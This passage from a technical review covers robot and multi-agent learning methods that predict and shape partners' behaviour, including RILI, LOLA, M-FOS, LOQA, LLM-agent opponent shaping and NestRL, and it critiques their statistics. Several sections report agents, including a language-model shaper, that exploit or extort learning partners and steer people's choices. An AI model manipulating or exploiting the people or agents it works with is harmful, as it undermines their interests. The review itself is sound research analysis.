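4. The policy receives all of these, so the robot can choose a safe action when the prediction is uncertain.

A decoder trains the first three networks by predicting the robot's rewards, and the policy again maximises reward across encounters.

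Suppose a robot last saw a target at 90 degrees on a circle. If some targets move 40 degrees forwards each time and others move 40 degrees back, the robot can't tell from the last encounter alone whether to expect 130 or 50 degrees next. If it has a record of the target at 10, 50 and then 90 degrees, it can infer that the target moves forwards and expect 130.

Parekh and Losey tested this with targets whose step around a circle could be anything up to half a turn in either direction. The step size had a 1 per cent chance of changing after each encounter, so the robot met roughly 300 rules over 30,000 encounters. RILI eventually performed as well as a robot that could see the target. LILI and SILI did no better than SAC, which has no model of the partner and goes to the middle of the circle. When the researchers froze the networks and brought back the first five partners, RILI still predicted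 them well.

LILI could hardly have predicted the target's moves in this test. Its encoder received only the last encounter, and when every step is equally likely, the target's last position does not help predict its next one. Xie and colleagues had already shown that the encoder can take several encounters as input, which would have made the comparison fairer. The 300 rules also did not depend on the robot's actions, so the test shows that RILI can predict many kinds of passive change, but not whether it can influence a partner.

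In other simulations, partners switched among four or five rules, some of them reactive. RILI again came close to the robot that could see the partner's strategy in chasing, driving and reaching tasks, but performance fell as partners changed rules more often. If the chance of a change is 1 per cent per encounter, there is a 96 per cent chance that the partner keeps the same rule through the four encounters RILI uses and the one it predicts. If the chance of a change is 20 per cent, this falls to 41 per cent. RILI also fell short of the ideal in a harder reaching task, where the partner chose a sequence of three goals out of eight, even after 50,000 encounters.

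### RILI with people

*RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) presents an earlier version of the algorithm, with a single encoder that reads the last four encounters and no separate description of the rule. To adapt to a new partner, a variant called RILI-Transfer freezes the policy and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then picks the movement with the highest predicted reward for that partner from those the robot has already learned. In simulation, RILI-Transfer adapted faster than starting again or continuing to train everything.

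In a user study comparing RILI-Transfer with SILI, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and a person stacked them. The robot's reward was higher the closer the stack was to a target tower hidden from the person. The researchers told six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in, a rule the robot had not encountered before. Half of the 18 people worked with each method, and each person built 35 towers. RILI-Transfer learned to space the blocks so that people picked them up in the right order. SILI often left the blocks at similar distances, and people then stacked them more or less at random.

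The difference over the last five towers was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test appears to have treated the 90 towers as independent results, even though they came from only 18 people. It is also unclear how much the robot influenced anyone's strategy in the usual sense, because people followed a rule they had been given and the robot learned which arrangement of blocks would produce the right tower under that rule.

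Parekh and Losey gave people more freedom in a game of tag. On each turn, a player hid by clicking a point on a circle, and a virtual robot tried to reach that point without seeing it. The robot caught the player if it finished within half a radius of the point. Twenty-two people played against both RILI and LILI. Each algorithm started untrained and learned from 15,000 encounters, about 680 per person, without being told when a new player began. RILI caught people 37 per cent more often than LILI.

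In early trials, players always moved to the diametrically opposite point. The researchers were concerned that everyone would follow the same rule, so they limited each move to a quarter of the circle. LILI assumes that everyone shares a rule, so the limit removed the behaviour that suited LILI best. The study shows that RILI does better when people's rules differ, but it can't show how often they would differ without the limit.

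RILI may also have influenced where people hid. The robot started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it did better when people hid there. Over the last 1,000 encounters, people chose the upper half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. But each player had about 680 encounters, so those 1,000 came from only the last two players or so, which is too few to conclude that RILI influences people in general.

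Learning from scratch took thousands of encounters, so for the next study Parekh and Losey trained the robots beforehand. A person sat across a table from a robot arm, and each chose one of five coloured blocks. The robot tried to match the person's choice without seeing it. Parekh and Losey had trained both algorithms over 10,000 encounters with a simulated person who sometimes chose the block farthest from the robot's last choice, sometimes copied the robot, and sometimes worked through the blocks in order. Eleven people then played 30 rounds with each algorithm.

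LILI chose the middle block 87 per cent of the time, although people chose it in only 34 per cent of rounds. The middle is the safe choice for a robot that can't predict its partner, because the reward depended on how close the robot came to the correct block. RILI chose the middle block 24 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for its partners, and it made more matches than LILI with ten of the eleven people. The reported test statistic (Z = −3.93) is larger in magnitude than eleven pairs can produce, so the test must have treated individual rounds as independent. A sign test that counts each person once gives p = 0.01, so the difference is still significant.

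The researchers asked participants to choose a pattern and keep to it, so the experiment tested how quickly the robot could recognise a fixed rule. The robot did so within 30 rounds. LILI did better than RILI with only one participant, who accidentally changed pattern between the two robots and used one that RILI had not practised with.

None of these studies included a version of RILI that predicts people without trying to influence them. LILI also maximises reward across encounters, so RILI's advantage over it in tag and in block-matching may come entirely from better prediction. Repeating the hockey comparison with people, using RILI with and without influence, would show whether influence also contributes.

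### A bound on performance with new partners

Parekh and Losey also derive a limit on how badly a trained RILI robot should do with partners it has never met. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds how well learned models carry over to new data. Scale the robot's cost (its reward with the sign reversed) to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average cost with new partners ≤ average cost with the N partners met + √[(KL + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

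KL measures how far the robot's learned estimates of z and p have moved from their neutral starting distribution. In words, the robot should do about as well with new people as with those it has already worked with, within a margin that shrinks as it works with more people and grows with how much it has learned from them.

The margin is wide for the number of people in a typical study. Even if the KL divergence were zero, with δ = 0.05 the margin would be 0.49 after 10 partners, 0.26 after 40 and 0.10 after 300. In simulations with 10 to 40 partners, the actual cost with 1,000 new partners stayed below the bound.

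The bound assumes that new partners come from the same distribution as the old ones. This may not hold when a robot trained on simulated partners starts working with people, or when one that has met only students moves to a factory. Co-adaptation can also undermine the assumption, even when the people stay the same. The bound treats rules of reaction as drawn at random, regardless of what the robot does, but if people change their rule because the robot has learned to exploit it, the robot's behaviour alters the distribution.

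The KL term accounts for what the robot has learned about z and p, but nothing in the bound accounts for fitting the network weights to the same N partners. A safer method is to stop training and then measure the cost with N new partners. For 40 partners, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a tighter margin of 0.19. This method still requires later partners to resemble those in the test.

### Later tests

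In simulation, the planner of Sagheb and colleagues outperformed RILI, a learned method. RILI expects its partner's rule to change, but only at random, whereas the planner also models how the robot's own actions change the rule. RILI had to relearn its partner after each change, which is a disadvantage when encounters are few. Unlike RILI, however, the planner needs a family of possible rules to choose from. The better choice for a real robot therefore depends partly on how well its designer can list in advance the ways people might react.

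Other research does not assume that a strategy stays fixed during an encounter. *A behavioural transformer for effective collaboration* (2023) replaces LILI's encoder with a transformer and includes simulated people who change their minds mid-encounter about where to pass a ball.

In tests with people, the driving and drone studies of Sagheb and colleagues both compared their methods with Stackelberg controllers, which calculate a person's best response from an assumed reward. Mun and colleagues also used Stackelberg controllers as the outside comparison for their merging car in 2026. Neither group tested LILI or RILI on people, though other researchers retested LILI in 2026 with partners trained to adapt. The best evidence that RILI works with people still comes from its three original studies, whose 51 participants were all from one university.

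## Taking a partner's next learning step into account

LILI and RILI use a record of past encounters to learn how a partner changes. A robot that already knows how its partner learns can instead calculate the partner's next change and how the robot's own behavior would alter it. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the two agents share some goals. In the cursor game, steering people required waiting for them to adapt, and this calculation could avoid that wait.

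### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, known as LOLA. It treats a policy as a list of adjustable numbers, the policy's parameters. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of agent 1 and agent 2, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the discounted rewards the two agents can expect. A naive learner treats the other agent as fixed and takes a small step up the slope of its own value:

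θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ is the slope with respect to θ₁, and δ is the size of the step.

LOLA assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, so that its next step will be

Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Agent 1 then maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), which is its value after agent 2 has taken that step. For a small step this is roughly

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

What agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 behaves, so Δθ₂ is itself a function of θ₁. Taking the slope of the whole expression with respect to θ₁, including the part that runs through Δθ₂, gives the LOLA update:

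θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The last term combines two effects. ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would redirect agent 2's next step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 moves in a given direction. (Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term, which arises because ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁.)

An older method by Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser, called look-ahead, also predicts agent 2's step. But it treats the predicted step as fixed and only looks for a good response to it, so it lacks the shaping term through which LOLA tries to influence that step.

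### What one step of foresight is worth

A constructed example shows the difference. Agent 1 chooses a number x, agent 2 chooses a number y, and their values are

V₁ = −½x² + y

V₂ = −½(y − x)²

Agent 1's reward increases with y and decreases as x moves away from zero. Agent 2's reward depends only on how closely y matches x. Each of agent 2's gradient steps closes a fraction η of the gap, so Δy = η(x − y).

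If agent 1 is naive, the slope of its value is −x, so it settles at x = 0. Agent 2 follows to y = 0, and agent 1 ends up with a value of 0. Look-ahead does no better, however accurately agent 1 predicts y, because the slope is −x for every value of y.

LOLA adds the shaping term, which here is η × 1 × 1, so the slope becomes −x + η and agent 1 settles at x = η. Once agent 2 has adjusted to y = x, agent 1's value is η − ½η², or 0.095 when η = 0.1. An agent with full foresight would know that y always ends up equal to x, so it would maximise −½x² + x by choosing x = 1 and get 0.5. This outcome is the Stackelberg equilibrium with agent 1 as leader.

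Between these extremes, an agent that looks n steps ahead expects y to move by 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ for every unit that x moves, and it settles at that value of x. With η = 0.1:

| Steps ahead | x | Agent 1's final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.326 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.439 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.493 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.5 |

Agent 1 therefore misses about four fifths of its possible gain when it looks only one step ahead. Agent 2 reaches its optimum, y = x, in every row, but only because matching x is its sole objective in this example.

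Agent 1 can also compensate for its short lookahead by assuming too large an η. If it assumes η = 1, it settles at x = 1 and gets the full 0.5, even if agent 2 learns ten times more slowly than that. But if it assumes a value above 2, it does worse than a naive agent.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues' best-known result comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

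Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which corresponds to almost constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat because of the shaping term. If agent 1 becomes more likely to defect after agent 2 defects, defecting becomes less valuable to agent 2, and agent 2's next learning step moves it towards cooperation.

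Foerster and colleagues report that agents played tit-for-tat 81.0 per cent of the time with LOLA and 20.8 per cent of the time without it. The rewards are clearer evidence than these percentages. The 20.8 per cent can't mean that a fifth of the pairs without LOLA cooperated, since those pairs' average reward would then have been about −1.8.

A naive learner also did better with a LOLA agent than with another naive learner, averaging −1.54 rather than −1.99 in the same test. The LOLA agent averaged −1.28.

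These agents could read each other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA without that access in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. Naive learners took both colours indiscriminately, so about half of their coins were their own colour. For LOLA agents, the share was about 80 per cent, but it fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its actions. Having to estimate the policy therefore removed about two thirds of LOLA's improvement over naive learners.

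### When both agents shape each other

LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. Suppose two robots claim amounts x and y of a shared workspace, where crowding hurts both, and receive x − ½(x + y)² and y − ½(x + y)². If they start with equal claims, naive learners settle at x + y = 1, where each gets 0. LOLA agents settle at a total of 1/(1 − η), where η is the learning rate each assumes for the other. At η = 0.1 the total is 1.11 and each gets −0.06, and at η = 0.5 it is 2 and each gets −1. Each robot claims more because it expects the other to back off, but neither does. If η is 1 or more, the claims grow without limit.

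Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, tested LOLA agents in a version of Chicken where each driver loses 100 points in a crash and gains or loses at most one point otherwise. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 points, so they crashed about 86 per cent of the time. Going straight had worked against most other learners because those learners gave way.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes two extensions that address these problems. COLA, by Timon Willi and colleagues, learns a pair of mutually consistent update rules, so each agent correctly predicts what the other will do. SOS, by Alistair Letcher and colleagues, improves stability by combining LOLA with look-ahead. In the workspace example, look-ahead alone brings the two robots' claims back to a total of 1, so they overclaim less when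 the shaping term has less weight. But reducing that weight also gives a robot less influence over a partner who really would have backed off.

### When the same behaviour has different parameters

LOLA's update also depends on how the agents parameterize their policies. In the quadratic example, suppose agent 2 stores its choice as w, where y = 2w. A gradient step on w moves y four times as far as a step on y would. LOLA then settles at x = 0.4 instead of 0.1, and agent 1 gets a payoff of 0.32 instead of 0.095.

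If agent 2 learns by adjusting w, LOLA's prediction of faster changes is correct. But an agent that sees only its partner's behaviour can't tell whether to model the partner with y or with w, and the choice changes how the agent itself acts. Zhao and colleagues showed that the problem also occurs in neural networks. Two pairs of networks with identical behaviour but different weights behaved very differently after a single LOLA update.

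Their solution, POLA, replaces gradient steps with a trade-off between higher value and smaller changes in behaviour. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 will switch to the policy π₂′ that maximises

V₂(π₁′, π₂′) − β_in × D(π₂, π₂′)

and chooses its own new policy π₁′ to maximise

V₁(π₁′, π₂′) − β_out × D(π₁, π₁′)

taking into account that π₂′ depends on π₁′. D measures how far the probabilities of actions have moved, and the two β values set how heavily such movement counts. Nothing in either expression refers to parameters, so partners that behave alike lead to the same update.

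An agent can rarely solve this exactly, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with many small gradient steps. In a prisoner's dilemma where the networks could remember the whole history of play, LOLA pairs often ended up always defecting. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other but mostly defected against a program that always defected. POLA agents behaved similarly when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its actions. But POLA usually needs many simulated games for each update, and two POLA agents still have the inconsistency that COLA was designed to fix.

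### Looking further ahead

To look more than one step ahead, Lu and colleagues treated the partner's learning as a game of its own. In their method, M-FOS, each move is a choice of policy for a whole episode of the underlying game. The agent's reward for the move is its total reward in that episode, after which the partner updates its policy. An ordinary learning algorithm can then search for the strategy that earns the most reward over, say, 100 of the partner's updates, without differentiating through any of them.

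LILI, like M-FOS, maximises reward across encounters, and it shifted the hockey striker's aim. This makes the two methods more alike than Lu and colleagues suggest when they place LILI among methods that cannot actively shape a partner's learning. However, LILI's partners reacted according to a fixed rule, while M-FOS trains against partners that run a learning algorithm.

In the prisoner's dilemma, longer foresight was much worse for a naive partner:

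| Agent paired with a naive learner | Agent's average | Naive learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 |

M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner, a naive learner, was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and outright defection. The naive learner scored below −2, less than it could have by always defecting, because its small updates never caught up with these switches.

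M-FOS could also exploit LOLA, scoring −0.73 against LOLA's −2.09 when trained with a genetic algorithm. When trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it scored −1.03 against LOLA's −1.02, which is close to plain cooperation. Lu and colleagues reported the better of the two results.

When M-FOS played against itself, both copies averaged −1.01. To get this result, Lu and colleagues first trained each agent with naive partners, then gradually replaced those partners with other M-FOS agents. Neither agent calculates the other's update, so they avoid an endless regress in which each models the other modelling it.

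### Shaping in larger tasks

M-FOS searches over whole policies, and POLA calculates its way through a partner's learning steps. Both become expensive when policies are large neural networks. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, replace the account of how the partner learns with a simpler assumption about how it chooses. They assume that the partner has an estimate Q of the long-run value of each action, and that it takes action b in state s with probability

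exp(Q(s, b)) / Σ_b′ exp(Q(s, b′))

Suppose a partner chooses actions using a softmax over their values, and it values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2. It will cooperate 27 per cent of the time. If the agent starts to retaliate, so that defecting is worth only 0, the partner will cooperate 73 per cent of the time. The agent can therefore change the partner's policy by changing what follows each action, and it can estimate this effect with about as much computation as ordinary reinforcement learning.

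LOQA took two hours to train on the Coin Game, and POLA took eight. They did about equally well against a player that always defects. Aghajohari and colleagues then enlarged the grid, which makes retaliation harder to discover because the players have further to walk. All three LOQA runs met a demanding standard of reciprocal cooperation on grids up to six squares wide, and two of the three met it at seven. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid wider than three. LOQA works only when the partner chooses from a list of separate actions, so it can't handle a partner that chooses a steering angle or a force.

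Advantage Alignment removes that restriction. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected on average. The algorithm replaces agent i's advantage at time t with

Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏAᵢ(k)] Aⱼ(t)

where j runs over the other agents, k runs over earlier times, and β sets the strength of the shaping. If things have recently gone better than expected for agent i, the bracket is positive and agent i favours actions that benefit the others. If things have gone worse, the bracket is negative and agent i favours actions that harm them. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, a bracket of 2 makes another agent's gain count for 0.36 of agent i's own, and a bracket of −2 makes it count as a loss of the same size. The result resembles tit-for-tat with a longer memory.

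*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the algorithm to a simulated economy of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk, which benefits everyone. The simulator's original settings didn't create much of a dilemma, because total wealth was lower when companies spent 0.5 per cent of their capital on mitigation (about 3,500) than when learners were self-interested (about 4,000). The researchers therefore made mitigation 70 times as effective.

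In the modified economy, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, including versions of PPO that rewarded investors for companies' environmental scores. It reached the same final climate risk with much less spending on mitigation. Agents trained to maximise the sum of all rewards no longer found the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment continued to find good outcomes with up to ten agents.

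This is better evidence about finding good joint policies than about influencing an unfamiliar partner. All the companies shared one set of parameters and all the investors shared another, so the agents were largely learning alongside copies of themselves. Duque and colleagues also attribute part of the success to estimates of expected reward that lag behind the improving policies early in training. Outcomes therefore look better than expected, which makes the bracketed term positive on average and leads the agents to favour one another. That would help them cooperate even if none of them influenced how the others learned.

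### Language model agents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can shape another that is still learning. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, and each chose its action by producing a single word or letter. The ordinary learner updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after each series of five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, so it could detect the effects of its partner's learning.

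| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt the stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing. Ordinary learners usually settled for hunting hares, which is safer, but the shaper led its partner to hunt the stag every time. In the last row, Garcia Segura and colleagues doubled the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation and left its partner's rewards unchanged. This turned a shaper that exploited its partner into one that nearly tripled its partner's reward.

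The extra information in the prompt did not explain the results, since an ordinary learner with a similar running count for the current episode still ended up in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The results also held for partners that initially cooperated about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. But the experiments used one small model that could not negotiate, explain itself or make threats, so they provide little evidence about larger models that can talk to each other.

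In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) question whether shaping needs special mechanisms. They trained sequence models, networks that choose actions from the full history of play, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against fixed policies drawn at random. It wasn't told which kind of partner it faced, so it had to work this out and respond within the game.

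This fast adaptation made the agents open to extortion. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy of one of these agents learned to take an unfair share. But when two such extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. In the full set-up, agents learned to cooperate reliably. They fell back to mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed partners or told the agents who they were facing.

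### Obstacles with human partners

Every partner in these experiments was a program, and most of the shaping methods need information that a person can't supply. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, review what each method requires and propose one, DUOS, that needs much less:

| Method | What the agent needs to know about its partner |
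|---|---|
| LOLA, POLA | Policy parameters or a fitted model of the policy; rewards; learning rule |
| M-FOS | The partner's policy in simple games; its rewards in the Coin Game |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Estimates of what different actions are worth to the partner |
| DUOS | The partner's actions |

A robot might estimate a person's policy and rewards, but the person's learning rule is harder to estimate. LOLA predicts that a partner will follow the slope of its own cost with the other agent held still, and the cursor game showed that people don't simply do this. A person may also not respond at all. In the quadratic example, if agent 2 keeps y at 0, agent 1's cost is only 0.005 with LOLA's choice of x = 0.1, but 0.5 with the far-sighted choice of x = 1. An agent that assigns probability p to its partner following all the way should choose x = p. Because LOLA looks only one learning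 step ahead, it is about as cautious as an agent that assigns its partner a 10 per cent chance of following, and that caution might be worth keeping with people.

A few encounters may not reveal which rule a person is using. Suppose x = 1 and y moves from 0 to 0.1. The partner may be closing a tenth of the gap to x, or a fifth of the gap to ½x. The next step takes y to 0.19 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, a difference that ordinary human variability would hide. But agent 1 should stay at x = 1 in the first case and drop to x = 0.5 in the second, where staying at 1 would leave it with a payoff of zero.

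Training these methods requires far more experience than that. The sampled version of LOLA used 4,000 episodes for each update, or about 16 years of data at one encounter per working day. In *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023), each trial lasted 1,000 episodes of 100 choices each, and the partners updated after every episode. Souly and colleagues also found that a shaper's benefit to the group shrank as the number of players grew from three to five, which matters for a robot that joins a team.

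The practical approach is to train an agent on simulated learners before it meets people. DUOS does the first of these steps. It learns an update rule over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, and afterwards uses only its own experience. It had the highest average normalised score in a five-game tournament that included methods able to inspect their partners' policies. But the base rule spent 40 per cent of its training against naive gradient learners, another 40 per cent against copies of itself, and the rest against partners that almost always made the same move. Later stages added opponents trained to exploit it, but all of its training partners were programs.

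Simulated learners can be much easier to exploit than people. The language model that earned 0.10 per round in the prisoner's dilemma could have earned at least 1 by defecting. It probably kept cooperating because it had almost stopped trying anything else, so it had little chance to learn that defecting earned more. Most people would presumably start defecting within a few rounds, and a shaper that had practised only on learners like this one would have no experience responding to that.

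## Training with partners that adapt

A robot that will work with strangers has to practise with other partners first. Partners with fixed policies don't adapt to the robot, so it can't learn from them how its behaviour changes a partner's. If it practises with another learner instead, the two adapt to each other, but they tend to settle on ways of coordinating that strangers don't share.

### Private conventions

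In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes how agents that train together might learn to hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". The trick earns points in training, but a new partner would think the hint was about blue cards.

A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both agents follow the same one. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, give an exact definition. Let J(π, π′) be the return when policy π plays with policy π′. The two policies share a convention if

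J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε

so pairing them costs at most a small amount ε, compared with the weaker of the two playing with its own copy. They follow different conventions if the pairing costs at least some larger amount δ.

To check for private conventions, researchers train agents with the same method several times from different random starts, then pair agents from different runs. They call this cross-play, as opposed to self-play, which pairs agents from the same run. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that the Other-Play method scored 23.98 out of 25 in self-play in three-player Hanabi but only 17.36 in cross-play, although it was designed to prevent arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) recommends cross-play as a first test because it is easy to run and agents that fail with other runs of their own method are unlikely to succeed with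 people. Agents that pass may still fail with people, since two runs of one method have more in common than a robot and a person do.

### Beliefs about a partner who has beliefs

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, propose training agents in layers, so that the robot practises with partners who react to it but are no longer learning. The idea comes from the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005. In an ordinary partially observable process, an agent has beliefs about the parts of the state it can't see. The interactive version adds the partner to the things the agent is unsure about. For an agent at level l,

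interactive state = (state of the environment, model of the partner at level l − 1)

where a model consists of the partner's beliefs and the policy that follows from them. Two cooks who have to agree on a salad illustrate the levels:

- A level-0 cook considers only the kitchen. It makes tomato salad whatever its partner does.
- A level-1 cook has beliefs about which level-0 cook it is working with. It watches what its partner reaches for, then helps with that dish.
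- A level-2 cook has beliefs about a level-1 partner, including what that partner believes about it. It may reach for a tomato partly so that its partner will see it.

Biswas and colleagues stop at level 2, citing psychological evidence that people reason about each other only to a limited depth. Exact belief updates would still be intractable, so NestRL instead uses a recurrent network to compress the history of play into a short list of numbers, zₜ. The policy chooses each action from zₜ and the current observation. LILI also gives its policy a learned summary of past play, so NestRL is a level-2 method mainly because of the partners it trains with.

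### Training in layers

The main test uses a version of Overcooked with three recipes. A divider separates the two cooks, and each recipe needs one ingredient from each side, so neither can finish a dish alone. They can't talk, and they have 40 steps to deliver a salad. They play five such episodes in a row with the same partner. Training has three stages:

1. The researchers write three fixed cooks, one for each recipe.
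2. Ten level-1 partners learn to work with all three fixed cooks. The researchers then freeze their networks.
3. The level-2 agent trains against the ten frozen partners without being told which one it has.

A frozen partner can still adapt to what has happened, as CooT does, but it can't learn a recipe or habit it didn't already have. NestRL therefore trains with partners whose behaviour changes by a fixed rule, which leaves out people who are still learning the task.

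Biswas and colleagues prove that layered training cannot produce what they call signalling conventions. These are ways of coordinating that depend on an arbitrary code and are incompatible with every other solution to the task. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The fixed policies at level 0 contain no such codes.
- Each learner achieves the highest possible average return against two or more equally likely partners, and some single policy could do as well as possible with every one of them.
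- The partners stay frozen while the learner trains.

If one policy can get the best result with every partner, any policy with the best average result must also do so. Such a policy therefore works with partners who use no code, which a signalling convention by definition can't do. The same argument applies one level up.

The second assumption is the most doubtful, because it implies that an agent can do as well without knowing its partner as it could if it did. An agent usually needs time to learn who its partner is, and Sriraman and colleagues point out that a generalist may therefore get less reward with a particular partner than a specialist would. If no policy is best with every partner, the proof no longer applies, and the policy with the highest average reward might even do badly with a few partners. Trained networks also only approximate the best policy.

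The theorem's definition of a signalling convention is also narrow. Suppose the level-2 agent learns a habit that all ten practice partners happen to respond to but most people would not. This is not a signalling convention in the theorem's sense, because it works with more than one partner's way of playing. The agent can learn such a habit by exploiting quirks that its frozen partners already have, even though it can't invent a code together with them.

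### Results with unseen partners

Biswas and colleagues trained nine pairs of agents in this kitchen, with both agents in each pair learning at once. These agents succeeded 100 per cent of the time with their training partners and 18.75 per cent with agents they had not trained with.

Much of this drop can be explained without a secret code, because each pair had settled on one recipe, and agents making different salads can't succeed together. No matter how nine pairs are split among three recipes, at least a quarter of the pairings between strangers will bring together agents that make the same dish. Since the success rate was below 19 per cent, some agents must have failed even when they agreed on the dish, and the researchers' breakdown by recipe confirms this. But disagreement about the dish could explain as much as 75 of the 81 percentage points lost. The theorem may therefore address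 the smaller part of the problem, while having a fixed cook for every recipe solves the rest.

Agents that trained in layers lost between 4.9 and 27.7 points when they moved from familiar to unfamiliar partners.

Biswas and colleagues then separated the effects of the practice partners and the network. They trained NestRL's architecture and five others, including LILI's, once each with fixed cooks and once each with level-1 partners. The table gives success rates with ten level-1 partners that were new to the agents. The paired test compares the two versions of each architecture with each partner.

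| Architecture | How it represents the partner | Practised with fixed cooks | Practised with level-1 partners | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NestRL | Memory trained only by reward | 63% | 82% | p = 0.004 |
| PACE | Learns to identify its training partners | 56% | 83% | No significant gain reported |
| Generalist | Plain recurrent memory | 53% | 87% | p < 0.001 |
| LIAM | Predicts what the partner sees and does | 50% | 70% | p = 0.015 |
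| LILI | Summary of the previous episode | 44% | 68% | No significant gain reported |
| LIAMX | As LIAM, with memory across episodes | 35% | 92% | p < 0.001 |

PACE's missing result is odd because its average gain was larger than NestRL's and its scores varied little between partners. Tests that pooled all the episodes detected significant gains more easily, but they treated the episodes as independent, as some tests in the RILI studies apparently did.

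Within each row the architecture stays the same, so the gain comes from the practice partners. NestRL's architecture did best after practice with fixed cooks, but it lost that lead once the others also practised with level-1 partners. But the table can't show which architecture is best, because each one was tested with partners built with that same architecture.

The test favours layered training. The researchers made the unseen partners by the same procedure as the practice partners, changing only the random seeds. They also chose the two groups so that level-1 agents from one seldom succeeded with level-1 agents from the other. This ensures that the test partners are unfamiliar, but it also selects partners with which an agent that has practised only with fixed cooks is likely to fail, because that agent is itself a level-1 agent.

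The size of the advantage also changed between versions of the work. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, an earlier abstract by the same researchers, NestRL succeeded 90 per cent of the time with eight unseen partners, while LIAM never did.

### Waiting, leading and probing

Level-1 agents learned to wait. In 85.5 per cent of episodes, they committed to a recipe after the fixed cook did, typically five steps later. Waiting is sensible with a partner who will reveal a preference, but two agents that both wait can waste the whole episode.

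The level-2 agent learned to commit to a recipe before its partner, and did so in 79.6 per cent of episodes. When it did, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84 per cent of the time. The other architectures committed first in 23 to 46 per cent of episodes after practice with fixed cooks, but those that the researchers analysed after practice with level-1 partners did so in 73 to 94 per cent.

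In episodes where someone put an ingredient on the plate, the success rate didn't depend significantly on who had committed first (88.7 per cent when the level-2 agent led, 83.1 per cent when it followed). But this comparison leaves out the episodes in which nobody plated anything, the deadlocks that leading is supposed to prevent.

A second, larger kitchen had six recipes, and each partner could make only two of them. The level-2 agent learned to test what its partner could make by picking up an ingredient and holding it while it watched. Partners who could use the ingredient typically picked up one of their own after 12 steps, and the others took 29. If the partner could not use the ingredient, the agent switched to a suitable one 61 per cent of the time.

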